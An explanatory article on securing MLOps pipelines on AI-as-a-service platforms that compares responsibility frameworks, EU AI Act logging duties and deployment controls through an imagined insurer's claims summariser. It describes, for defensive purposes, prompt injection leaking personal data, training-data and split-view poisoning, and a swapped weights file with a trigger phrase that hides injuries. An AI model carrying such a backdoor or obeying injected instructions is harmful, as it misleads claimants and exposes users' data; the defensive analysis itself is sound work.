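# Securing the MLOps pipeline: who deploys, configures and logs AI-as-a-service platforms

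## What an MLOps pipeline is and who takes part in it

An MLOps pipeline is the set of tools and steps that takes a machine-learning model from data through training and testing to live service and monitoring. The name combines "machine learning" and "operations" and is modelled on DevOps, the practice of building, testing and releasing ordinary software through one automated process. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, dates the idea to 2015 and says it is meant to close the gap between building a model in isolation and running it in practice. Many organisations now run some or all of the pipeline on an AI-as-a-service platform, which lets customers use, adapt or host AI models on infrastructure that someone else runs. Several companies then share the job of securing the pipeline, and how they divide it depends on what the customer has rented.

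Here, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model, which produces text, can have billions of weights. Training means adjusting the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to what the builders want. Inference means running the trained model on new input to get an output, without changing the weights. The weights are stored in files, so anyone who can copy those files has the model, and replacing them changes every system that loads them.

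### From data to live service

Sources divide the pipeline into stages differently. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses four: data processing, training, testing and deployment. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has nine, but two of them, continuous integration and continuous training, are automation that runs across the others. Continuous integration tests each change wherever in the pipeline it occurs, and continuous training repeats the earlier stages when new data arrives. Six stages are enough to follow a model from start to finish: data, training, registry, deployment, serving and monitoring. Each stage consumes and produces artefacts, which are files such as a dataset, a set of weights or a container image (a program bundled with the software libraries it needs).

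Rio de Janeiro's project to predict heavy rain up to six hours ahead, described in *Gypscie* (Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the early stages of a pipeline. In the data stage, engineers gather readings from radar, rain gauges, ocean buoys and weather stations, keep only the days on which rainfall passed a threshold, and clean what remains to produce a training dataset. In the training stage, model developers run several learning algorithms on that dataset and measure how well each one predicts. Each attempt produces a set of weights and its scores.

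The model registry stores approved model versions and records where each came from, including the data used to train it. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text for applied researchers, describes a registry that labels each version as staging, production or archived, so that a team can tell a candidate from the model now in use. The Rio project uses a broader catalogue, which gives every artefact a unique identifier and records each model's creation date and training dataset. Porto and colleagues leave it to the user to declare that one artefact is a new version of another, so the catalogue's history depends partly on what users choose to enter.

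Deployment puts a registered model into service. *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (2025) describes a sequence for industrial plants in which engineers package the model as a self-contained unit and install it in a serving environment. According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, the model should pass automated performance tests and manual review before these steps. Deployment produces a packaged model and an endpoint, the network address to which other programs send requests. OpenSSF assigns continuous deployment jointly to a security engineer, a machine-learning engineer and an infrastructure engineer.

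Serving is inference for real users, either one request at a time or in batches. It produces logs as well as the outputs users wanted. In Rio, for example, a forecast above 50 mm of rain an hour sets off an alarm. In monitoring, engineers use the logs to compare incoming inputs with those in the training data. When the two have diverged, they retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Monitoring produces alerts and decisions, which send the work back to the data stage.

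Few organisations train a large language model from scratch. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on such models, describes an early choice between integrating a general-purpose model as is and training or fine-tuning one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A company that sells general-purpose models may end its pipeline once the model is trained, since the model is its product. The customer's pipeline then starts with the model's weights, and the customer has probably never seen the data used to train them.

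Language models also add components to manage besides weights. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) lists among them prompt wording, guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, and retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A change to any of these can alter the answers while the weights stay the same, so a registry that covers only weights would not record it. The survey also gives reason to treat tidy pipeline diagrams with caution, because the transport and logistics case studies it reviewed contained plenty about developing models but limited evidence on how anyone retrains, versions, deploys or monitors them afterwards.

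### Three forms of AI-as-a-service

"AI-as-a-service" is a business term whose meaning has shifted. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) divided the market into infrastructure that customers use for their own machine learning and ready-made models that process customers' inputs, and applied the term only to the ready-made models. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sorted services by how much control the customer has, from platforms that automate the training of a custom model down to fully managed services. For security, it is more useful to classify services by who operates each layer of the system. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), does this and arrives at three categories that cloud customers already know: software, platform and infrastructure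 "as a service".

The provider of a finished application runs everything from the hardware to the user interface. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, is a current example. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, an employee types a request, Microsoft's software fetches emails and documents the employee already has permission to open, and a language model in a Microsoft-controlled environment writes the reply. Microsoft filters the reply before the employee sees it.

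A managed platform supplies a catalogue of models, tools for fine-tuning them and machines to serve them, and the customer builds an application on top. One example is Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* describes a catalogue of more than 200 foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that customers adapt for their own uses. The product was called Vertex AI until 2026, and Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) calls the change a significant rebranding. Much security guidance, including CoSAI's, still uses the old name.

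In the third form, a customer rents a virtual machine on a service such as Amazon's EC2, installs a model and the software that serves it, and runs both. The customer has the most control in this form but also has to do the most work.

The same model name can refer to more than one form of service. CoSAI lists Anthropic's Claude both as a finished application and as one of the models available through managed platforms. Two companies may both say that they "use Claude" when one manages only usage policies and account settings and the other has built an entire application that it must defend.

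### The ordinary cloud split

Cloud companies had a rule for dividing security work with customers long before they sold language models. Under the AWS *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware, networks and virtualization software. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning its data, who can access that data, and the settings of the services it rents.

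The customer's responsibilities vary with the service. On an EC2 machine, the customer patches the operating system, maintains any software it installs and configures the firewall. With Amazon's storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions. Microsoft lists four responsibilities that customers keep under every arrangement: data, endpoints (here the devices people connect from), accounts and access management.

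Across the three forms of AI-as-a-service, CoSAI and AWS divide the main tasks roughly as follows.

| Form | The provider runs | The customer still handles |
|---|---|---|
| Finished application | Infrastructure, model serving, the application and its safety systems | Usage policies, data classification, application settings, user training |
| Managed platform | Infrastructure, model catalogue, programming interfaces, basic guardrails | Choice of model, fine-tuning decisions, application design and its safety systems |
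| Rented machines | Buildings, hardware, network, virtualisation | Operating system, firewall rules, serving software, model, application |

AI adds security duties for both provider and customer. Microsoft takes responsibility for model hosting and platform-level safeguards, and makes customers responsible for protecting sensitive data and defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model then treats as an instruction. Microsoft writes in its companion page on AI that security duties generally rest with whoever performs a task, but that a provider may choose to expose a security control to the customer as a configuration option. The provider can therefore build a safeguard and leave its use to the customer. In such cases, the division of duties depends partly on the provider's product decisions, and customers have to read the product's documentation to learn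 which duties are theirs.

### Parties, settings and records

Several parties take part in a system of this kind. The model provider trains a model and supplies it to others. The platform provider runs the AI-as-a-service platform. The deploying organisation, which the EU AI Act calls the deployer, uses the AI system under its own authority. A contractor or software firm often builds or runs part of the application. Users type the requests and read the answers. CoSAI distinguishes eight roles, including data providers and the people who govern AI inside an organisation. One company can hold more than one role. Google, for example, both trains Gemini and runs the platform that serves it. For each part of the system, formal frameworks also try to name one party that is accountable for the outcome, no matter who does the work.

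A setting is a value that changes how a system behaves or what it exposes, without changing its code. A default is the value a setting has until someone changes it. A credential is a secret or token, such as an API key, that proves to a system who or what is calling it.

Logs come in three kinds, and a platform may keep one without the others. An administrative log records changes to settings, permissions and resources. An access log records who called which model or opened which data, and when, but not the content. A content log records the prompts sent to a model and its responses. An audit checks such logs, and the settings behind them, against a stated standard.

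Copilot shows how closely logs can depend on settings. Microsoft stores each prompt and response in the user's Exchange Online mailbox, along with further data for auditing, and the customer's retention policy determines how long they stay, for instance 30, 90 or 365 days. An investigator who arrives on day 31 may find a full content log or nothing, depending on the retention period an administrator chose months earlier, perhaps to limit storage costs or protect privacy.

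### An insurer's claims summariser

An insurer might want a language model to summarise claims, because a claim file may hold medical reports, invoices and months of letters, and a claims handler needs the gist on one page. Sentry Insurance, a mutual company in Wisconsin that covers 28,000 businesses, already uses Claude for this. Its claims and technology chief told Carrier Management (2025) that summarising claims this way alone saves tens of thousands of hours.

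Reliance on outside suppliers is common among insurers. The European insurance regulator, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds of them using generative AI, though mostly in trials. Respondents said they depend heavily on third parties, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's digest of the results, 38% use retrieval, 21% fine-tune a model, and 27% do neither and use a model as supplied. Insurers that fine-tune are a minority, but such an insurer makes the better example because it has to operate every stage of the pipeline rather than just send text to someone else's model.

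The imagined insurer selects closed claims that experienced staff summarized well, uploads them to a managed cloud platform, and uses them to fine-tune a vendor's model. The platform stores the new weights in its registry. After tests and an approval, the insurer's data team deploys them to an endpoint. Claims handlers reach the endpoint only through a gateway, a program that checks who is asking, forwards the request to the platform with its own credential, and passes the summary back. The insurer has hired a contractor to run the gateway.

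Four organisations are now involved in turning a claimant's medical report into the summary a handler sees: the vendor that trained the original model, the platform provider, the contractor and the insurer. The usual division of responsibility in cloud services covers only the platform provider and its customer. It leaves out the contractor and does not determine who on the customer's side may change what.

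Suppose details of one claimant's illness turn up in the summary of another person's claim. The cause might be the fine-tuning data, a new version of the model, a filter that someone switched off, or a fault in the gateway. To find out, the insurer would want to see the prompts and responses. Insurers do plan for this. RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, another law firm's reading of the EIOPA results, names prompt and output logging as a key part of their governance. But the insurer's data team deployed the model, the platform provider chose the defaults for its filters and logs, and the contractor runs the only software that can identify which employee made the request. With deployment, configuration and logging split among three parties, the insurer has to work out which of them could have prevented the leak and which can show how it happened.

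## Responsibility, accountability and control

After the leak, everyone who works on the insurer's claims summariser might agree that somebody was responsible for logging the prompts but disagree about who it was, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. A party can be responsible for a log because it runs the log, because it must answer for whether the log exists, because it is legally liable if the log is missing, or because it has permission to switch the log on. Each of these descriptions could fit a different party.

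### Four senses of responsibility

In the narrowest sense, the person responsible for a task is the one who does it. If an engineer on the insurer's data team sets up the content log, that engineer is responsible for the setup. Project managers often record such assignments in a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), where "responsible" means only the person who does the work.

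Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome. If nobody can read last month's prompts, the insurer's head of security has to explain why to the board, even if they have never opened the platform's console. The head of security would remain accountable even if a contractor ran the log.

Legal liability means owing damages or a fine. Statutes, contracts and courts determine who is liable, regardless of how a company's internal chart assigns responsibility. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot made a customer a promise that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The customer sued, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada was liable as the company that deployed the chatbot.

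Control is the technical power to make something happen. A cloud platform checks an account's permissions, not its holder's job title. A junior employee with administrator rights can therefore switch off a content log that a head of security without those rights cannot switch back on.

Problems arise when one party is accountable for something another party controls. The contractor's technician can delete the gateway's records, but the insurer's head of security has to explain the loss. The accountable party can obtain the relevant permission itself or use a contract to bind whoever has it. If it does neither, it can only explain the failure afterwards.

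### Five layers and eight roles

CoSAI's framework, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, deals mainly with accountability. It divides an AI system into five layers. The business and usage layer covers policy, staff training and industry-specific rules. The information layer covers data and who may use it. The application layer is the software around the model, and the platform layer consists of the services that host, fine-tune and run the model. The model provider layer covers the model's development, from training data to release.

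The framework's eight roles, which are spread across these layers, are model provider, data provider, platform provider, operator of model serving, provider of agent frameworks, application developer, AI governance and user. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. CoSAI treats platforms for building agents as a separate type of service from finished applications, managed platforms and rented machines. Its matrix gives the customer's share of responsibility for each layer as follows.

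| Layer | Finished application | Managed platform | Agent platform | Rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

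In CoSAI's matrix, 11 of the 20 customer cells are labelled "Shared", so most customers can learn little from the matrix alone about who is responsible for each layer. The 20 matching provider cells are no more informative, because all are labelled "Provider-managed". CoSAI defines "Provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer, and "Customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. For rented machines, the matrix applies both labels to every layer, even though the definitions contradict each other.

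CoSAI's longer tables avoid the contradiction by listing each side's tasks separately, so they are a better starting point for customers. Providers' documents are still changing. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI, but an AWS compliance guide refers to one by name.

### One accountable party for each activity

The framework's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The "Shared" cells can be consistent with this rule, because CoSAI uses the label where both sides have defined, complementary obligations, and one layer contains many activities that could each have a single owner. The tables in the appendix cover 17 components, such as usage policy and application safety systems, and each has exactly one accountable party. For identity and access management, for example, the platform provider does the work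 and the customer organisation is accountable. The insurer would therefore be accountable for which contractors can access its model, even though the platform's software checks every login.

The rule does not hold for the most independent agents. CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only supply information, to L5, which act with full autonomy. At the two lowest levels, the organisation that uses the agent has primary accountability for everything the agent does. The claims summariser falls within these levels because a handler starts each request. At the two highest levels, the agent provider and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour, and the organisation remains accountable for the limits it sets. If the insurer let such an agent settle small claims overnight, the provider and the developer would therefore share accountability for how it behaved. If the agent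 wrongly refused a claim, the claimant would presumably still sue the insurer.

The tables also lack detail on the customer's side. They have five columns for eight roles, and one column covers the whole "End User/Organization". At the insurer, that column would include the claims handler who types a request, the compliance officer who writes the policy and the data team with administrator rights. CoSAI expects each organisation to work out such details during a rollout that starts with 30 days of assessment, then write the assignments into its vendor contracts. If an organisation skips this step, the tables won't show which of its staff or teams is accountable.

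CoSAI's assignment of "Model Accountability & Auditability" is the hardest to defend. The model provider is accountable, the application developer does the work, and the platform provider and the customer organisation support them. But on some managed platforms, only the customer can switch on the content log. The vendor that trained the insurer's original model has no permissions in the insurer's cloud account, so it would be accountable for a log it can neither start nor read.

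CoSAI may have meant only that a model provider should make its model easier to audit by documenting its training data, numbering its versions and signing its files, all of which CoSAI asks for elsewhere. The assignment would then be sensible, but no row would make one party accountable for recording the prompts and responses of an application like the insurer's. The insurer might also count as a model provider, because CoSAI's description of that role includes organisations that tune models. It would then have both accountability and control, provided that it realised it had the role.

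CoSAI handles the retention of agents' session logs better because it gives each party a task within its power. The organisation's governance staff must decide whether a retention schedule applies to the logs, and the platform provider must supply the controls to carry out that decision.

### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI illustrates its rule with a chatbot that serves a company's customers and has access to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data. Four parties are accountable, each for something different:

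- The model provider answers for how susceptible the base model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections such as isolating customers from one another, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for input checks, guardrails and data access controls, which should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
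- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access and maintaining a response plan.

Giving each company something specific to inspect and repair improves on a general argument about fault. CoSAI expects this clarity to eliminate finger-pointing during incidents, but it offers only an example and no record of an organisation using the framework in a real incident.

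The division is harder to apply when the deploying organisation and the developer disagree. Suppose the chatbot was meant to look up orders, but its database credential also gave it access to a table of home addresses. If the organisation had told the developer to limit the chatbot to orders, the developer failed to build the control, but if the organisation had never defined a limit, it was responsible for the failure. An investigator would need the written access rules, an administrative log showing who granted the permission, and a content log showing what the attacker typed. In CoSAI's example, nobody is accountable for keeping either log.

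A second table divides responsibility for the text that goes into the model. On a managed platform, the customer is responsible for what users type and for the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Responsibility for retrieved documents is "Shared", so if the attacker had hidden the instruction in one, the table would not show who should have screened it. CoSAI also does not say who should detect and contain the attack. That question appears in the appendix as a sample prompt for a language model that has the framework as its instructions.

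In its framework, CoSAI leaves liability to legislation and contracts, and advises organisations to agree on remedies with their vendors at each boundary between layers. People whose data is leaked are not parties to those contracts. They could have a claim against the deploying organisation even if the developer caused the leak, and the organisation would then have to recover its losses from the developer.

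### Two other ways to divide the roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, publishes a catalogue of specific safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. The current version, described in Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and separate guidelines for five roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines these roles. A model provider develops and trains models, an "orchestrated service provider" runs the AI platform, a cloud service provider supplies the underlying infrastructure, an application provider builds the software that people use, and an AI customer uses the service.

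The Cloud Security Alliance's controls LOG-15 and LOG-16 call for logging all model inputs and outputs, including their content. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) addresses the detailed instructions for both controls to "All Actors", and the alliance repeats them in its guidelines for customers. It adds little for particular roles beyond saying that platform providers should keep each customer's logs separate and customers should periodically review logs for misuse. If the four organisations behind the claims summariser all followed the text literally, each would store a copy of the claimant's medical report, and the model vendor would need access to prompts that the insurer may have good reason to withhold.

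Giving every party a duty to log makes it more likely that at least one log exists. It helps less in a dispute, because every party is equally at fault for a missing log. The matrix does have a field for the ownership of each control, as Bregkou notes, and LOG-14 calls for immediate notice to "the accountable party" when monitoring fails, so someone has to name that party beforehand.

The configuration controls distinguish more clearly between the parties. Every organisation should define an approved baseline set-up for each critical asset, including its logging defaults, and should block or flag unauthorised changes. Under CCC-05, everyone except the customer should also obtain the customer's explicit authorisation before making a change that materially affects the customer's environment. A platform provider would breach that control if it switched off the insurer's content log during an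 upgrade without asking, but not if it had never switched the log on.

Role labels can also leave work unassigned. The Cloud Security Alliance assigns the shared duties under MDS-01, its control for training pipeline security, to model providers and cloud providers. It marks the control "Not Applicable" for orchestrated service providers and AI customers. The insurer, however, is a customer that trains a model on a managed platform. The control covers its fine-tuning only if the insurer also reads the guidelines for model providers, or the platform company reads those for cloud providers. The alliance evidently had a different kind of customer in mind, because it says in a note on a related control that the customer does not train the model.

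*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard that the standards body ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Its main roles are developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of data. The other two roles are end-users and affected entities. Cloud and AI platforms have no role of their own. Under the standard, developers and system operators should ensure that their contracts with cloud services support compliance, so a platform provider that does not also develop or operate the system is covered mainly through its customers' contracts.

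ETSI requires ("shall") system operators to log system and user actions, partly to support incident investigations. It also requires developers to create an audit trail covering the system's models, datasets and prompts, but only recommends ("should") that they log changes to system prompts and other model configuration. Log analysis is also only a recommendation, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without analysing its logs. ETSI does not expressly ask operators to record user inputs or model outputs, so an access log might be enough for ETSI where the Cloud Security Alliance calls for a content log.

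ETSI requires developers and system operators to use threat modelling and risk management to address any security risk that arises when someone adds or changes a configuration option. System operators must also give users guidance on configuration, and an outside developer must supply the information operators need to do so.

The nearest role for each of the four organisations behind the claims summariser depends on the framework.

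| Organisation | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Model provider | Model provider | Developer |
| Platform provider | Platform provider, model serving | Orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider | No separate role |
| Gateway contractor | Application developer | Application provider | System operator |
| Insurer | AI governance, user, possibly model provider | AI customer, possibly model provider | System operator, developer, data custodian |

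The contractor is a system operator because ETSI includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. The insurer is also a system operator, so the standard requires both to keep logs, but it does not specify which of them must record the employee behind each request. All three frameworks are voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts them. The insurer could choose any of them, as long as its contracts with the other companies use the same role names and name the company that must record which employee made each request.

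### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Bregkou finds that the Act fully covers 50 of the 247 controls in the voluntary AI Controls Matrix, partly covers 112 and has no counterpart for 85.

The AI Act separates the ability to log from the duty to keep logs. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. Logs must capture events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification systems. For other systems, it does not specify whether a log must contain prompts or responses.

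The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It has two further duties. Article 13 requires its instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 19 requires it to keep the logs that the system generates, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, again only for logs under its control. Other EU or national law can change the period, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law, which matters for logs that contain medical details. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

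None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. Its preamble mentions late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the changes as affecting both providers and deployers.

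### Which logs are under the insurer's control

A tool that only summarises claims is probably not high-risk, because the insurance uses the Act lists as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. If the insurer began to use the summaries to price health cover, it would be a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. It would probably also be the provider, because it had the system developed and put it into service under its own name for its own use. The insurer would then have both retention duties, each limited to logs under its "control", a term the Act does not define.

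A content log that the platform writes to a storage account rented by the insurer is under the insurer's control on any sensible reading. The insurer can read, keep or delete the files, even though the platform provider owns the disks. But the insurer cannot open any logs that the platform provider keeps for its own purposes, such as detecting abuse, or decide how long they are kept. Articles 19 and 26 would not oblige the platform provider to keep those logs, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of this system.

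It is harder to say who controls the gateway's access log, which is stored on the contractor's machines and is the only record of which employee made each request. The contractor has control in the sense of being able to operate the log. If control means a legal right to give orders about the log, the insurer has it too, as long as the contract lets the insurer demand copies and set the retention period. The legal reading seems better, since a company would not normally escape a record-keeping duty by paying someone else to hold its files. But if the contract does not address the log and the contractor is neither provider nor deployer, it is unclear whether anyone has to keep it.

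There may also be no content log, because nobody switched it on. Article 12 concerns what a system technically allows, so a system whose log is available but off arguably complies. Articles 19 and 26 concern logs the system has generated, so an insurer without a log has no logs to keep. A regulator could argue that leaving the log off for the life of the system defeats the traceability that Article 12 is meant to secure. The regulator would have a firmer argument if the instructions for use told the deployer to switch the log on, because the Act requires deployers to follow those instructions and leaving the log off would be a breach. Here, though, the insurer is also the provider and would be writing its own instructions.

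The duty is reasonably limited to logs under a party's control, because a party cannot preserve a file it cannot reach. But the limit also gives the insurer an incentive to have less control, because it may not have to keep a log that it leaves with a contractor on vague terms. An insurer that wants to trace a leak should have the contractor copy the gateway log to the insurer's storage every day. From 2 December 2027, the insurer would have to keep those copies for at least six months if the system is high-risk, unless another law sets a different period.

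## Deployment: who may change a model and put it into service

Six months of stored prompts and summaries would help the insurer trace a leak only if it also knew which version of the model produced each summary. More people than the insurer intended may be able to choose a version and put it into service.

Deployment here means an authorised change to what is live. A system is live when it answers real requests, and what is live includes everything that shapes the answers: the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the documents available for retrieval and the software that connects them. A change is authorised if someone with the right to make it decided to make it. Only authorisation distinguishes a deployment from tampering, because an attacker who replaces the weights performs the same technical operation as the insurer's data team.

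Training produces candidate weights but does not change the live system. Release gives people outside the organisation access to a model, either through a service or by publishing the weights. A model that only a company's own staff use is deployed but not released, while a company that posts weights for others to download and runs nothing itself has only released the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses "deployed" broadly, covering models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A model in a platform's catalogue is available to every customer, but a customer deploys it only by connecting it to an application that handles real requests.

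### Attacks at each stage

*Towards Secure MLOps* uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, to match attacks to stages of the pipeline. The survey's summary lists 29 techniques and gives a real incident or a demonstration for 26 of them. It marks eight as familiar from ordinary IT security, including phishing, stolen credentials and privilege escalation, in which an attacker turns limited access into administrator rights. Researchers staged many of these examples, so they are better evidence that the attacks work than that criminals use them.

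Familiar attacks, such as logging in with stolen credentials, may matter most for deployment. The survey cites research by IBM's X-Force team, which found that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on machine-learning platforms run by Microsoft, Google and BigML. In a separate exercise on Microsoft's Azure, a red team (security staff who play the attacker) started with an ordinary user's stolen credentials, gained administrator access and corrupted a model's outputs.

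*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the defensive work among eight roles, from the business stakeholder who sets policy to a specialist "SecMLOps engineer" who tests security and leads incident response. The MLOps engineer puts models into production. The table below combines these roles with the survey's attacks and controls.

| Stage | Asset at risk | Typical attack | Main control | Usual owner | Record it should leave |
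|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training records | Poisoned records or web pages | Screening of new data, documented sources | Data engineer | Source, date and hash of each dataset |
| Training | Weights and training code | A malicious software package | Restricted environment, package scanning | Data scientist | Data, code and settings of each run |
| Registry | Approved versions | An altered entry that gets a bad model approved | Signed entries, few people with write access | MLOps engineer | Who added and who approved each version |
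| Deployment | The live version | A modified file presented as a routine update | Second-person approval, signature check at loading | MLOps engineer | Approver, hash and time of each change |
| Serving | Endpoint and users' data | Prompt injection, or mass queries that copy the model | Authentication, query limits, input checks | MLOps engineer | Access log, and a content log where needed |
| Monitoring | Logs and alerts | Altered logs that hide an incident | Separate log storage, checks for unusual behaviour | SecMLOps engineer | Alerts, findings and responses |

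Controls at one stage do not make up for a gap at another. For example, insecure defaults in serving software can expose an endpoint even when every file behind it is genuine.

The eight roles describe a single organisation, with no outside platform or contractor among them, so the insurer would have to decide for itself which company fills each one. Zhang and colleagues' role table also includes nobody who approves a deployment. The MLOps engineer coordinates the people who build the model and then deploys it, while the SecMLOps engineer assesses security. An organisation that adopts these roles should state that the security assessment can stop a deployment. Otherwise the MLOps engineer, who is under pressure to ship the model, will also decide whether it is ready.

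### Hashes, signatures and the gate

Deployment controls start by identifying each artefact by its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives an unrelated one. To find a different file with the same hash as an approved one, an attacker would need about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

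A hash stored beside the file gives little protection, because anyone who can overwrite the file can probably overwrite the hash as well. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The engineer who trained the model computes a signature from the hash and a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature:

- Signing: signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)
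- Checking: Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) gives true or false

The check gives "true" only if the file is unchanged and the signer had the private key.

The next control is a signed record of origin, or provenance. For the insurer's model, it would list the hashes of the training data and the vendor's original weights, the version of the training code, the run's settings and the account that started it. Zhang and colleagues want every dataset, training run and model to be traceable so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. OpenSSF proposes extending two tools from ordinary software to machine learning: Sigstore, which signs files, and SLSA, a set of graded requirements for documenting and protecting software builds. The record is more reliable if the training platform writes it automatically than if an engineer types it in afterwards.

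The model registry should accept only versions that arrive with a record of origin and a valid signature on the model file's hash. Someone other than the author then reviews the test results and signs the same hash with a different key. The approver signs the hash because somebody could later attach a label such as "version 4" to another file.

The last control is a gate in the serving environment. Each time the environment loads a model, the gate recomputes the file's hash, compares it with the approved hash, checks both signatures and confirms that they come from different people. It also confirms that the registry still lists the version for production, because an old model with a known flaw still has valid signatures. The gate rejects any file that fails a check, including an unsigned file. *Towards Secure MLOps* gives an example from ordinary software, in which an organisation configured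 AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, to execute only code signed by a trusted developer.

The gate has to check the model before it loads. Some common weight formats, notably Python's "pickle", can run hidden code as the file opens, so a later check could come too late. Hashing very large files also takes time, which gives engineers a reason to skip it. The survey describes a system called Sentry that runs the checks on graphics processors, orders of magnitude faster than on ordinary processors.

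### A weights file swapped after approval

Suppose the insurer's data team finishes version 4 of the claims summariser on a Monday. The training run writes a weights file whose hash begins 7c41, and the engineer who ran it signs that hash. On Tuesday a colleague from the security team reads the test results, samples some summaries and signs the same hash. The registry marks version 4 as approved for production.

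That night, an attacker with a stolen credential overwrites the file in storage. The replacement writes ordinary summaries, but if a letter contains a certain phrase, it leaves out any mention of an earlier injury. The file's name, size and version number stay the same, and the registry still shows it as approved.

On Wednesday the platform restarts the endpoint and fetches version 4. If it checks only the label, it loads the attacker's file, and the two approvals give staff too much confidence in it. If a gate recomputes the hash, the result begins with e09b instead of 7c41, so the gate blocks the load, keeps version 3 in service and alerts the data team.

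The attacker could try to pass the comparison by changing the recorded hash to e09b, but the signatures would then fail because both people signed 7c41. If the attacker had also stolen the engineer's private key, they could produce one valid signature for the new file but would still lack the approver's. Someone with administrator rights over the serving environment could more easily switch the gate off. The approval process therefore protects the model only if few people can disable it and any change they make leaves a record, preferably in a tamper-evident log.

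If the attacker had swapped the file on Monday, before anyone signed it, both colleagues would have signed the bad version and every later check would have passed. A check at loading also cannot detect later changes to the weights in the server's memory.

An insurer on a managed platform can sign its own files and require a second approval, but the platform's software fetches and loads the weights. Only the platform provider can build a check at that point. Without one, the insurer's protection ends when it hands over the file, even though the insurer might be accountable under CoSAI's framework for the model it tuned. Before signing the contract, the insurer should ask whether the platform verifies customers' signatures every time it loads a model or only when it first receives the file.

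### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that the holder of a key signed a particular file. It does not show that the model is accurate, that the approver read the test results or that the training data were sound. If someone poisoned the data before training, the pipeline would still hash, sign and deploy the resulting model.

Tests may not find the problem either. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports experiments in which poisoning 0.01% of a dataset produced errors on chosen targets while overall accuracy stayed stable. If the insurer trained on 20,000 closed claims, 0.01% would be two claims, although the same proportion may not work in a much smaller dataset. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes web pages shortly before an automated collector visits them, so the training data contain text an ordinary visitor never sees. Hashing the collected pages would only show whether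 the poisoned text had changed since collection.

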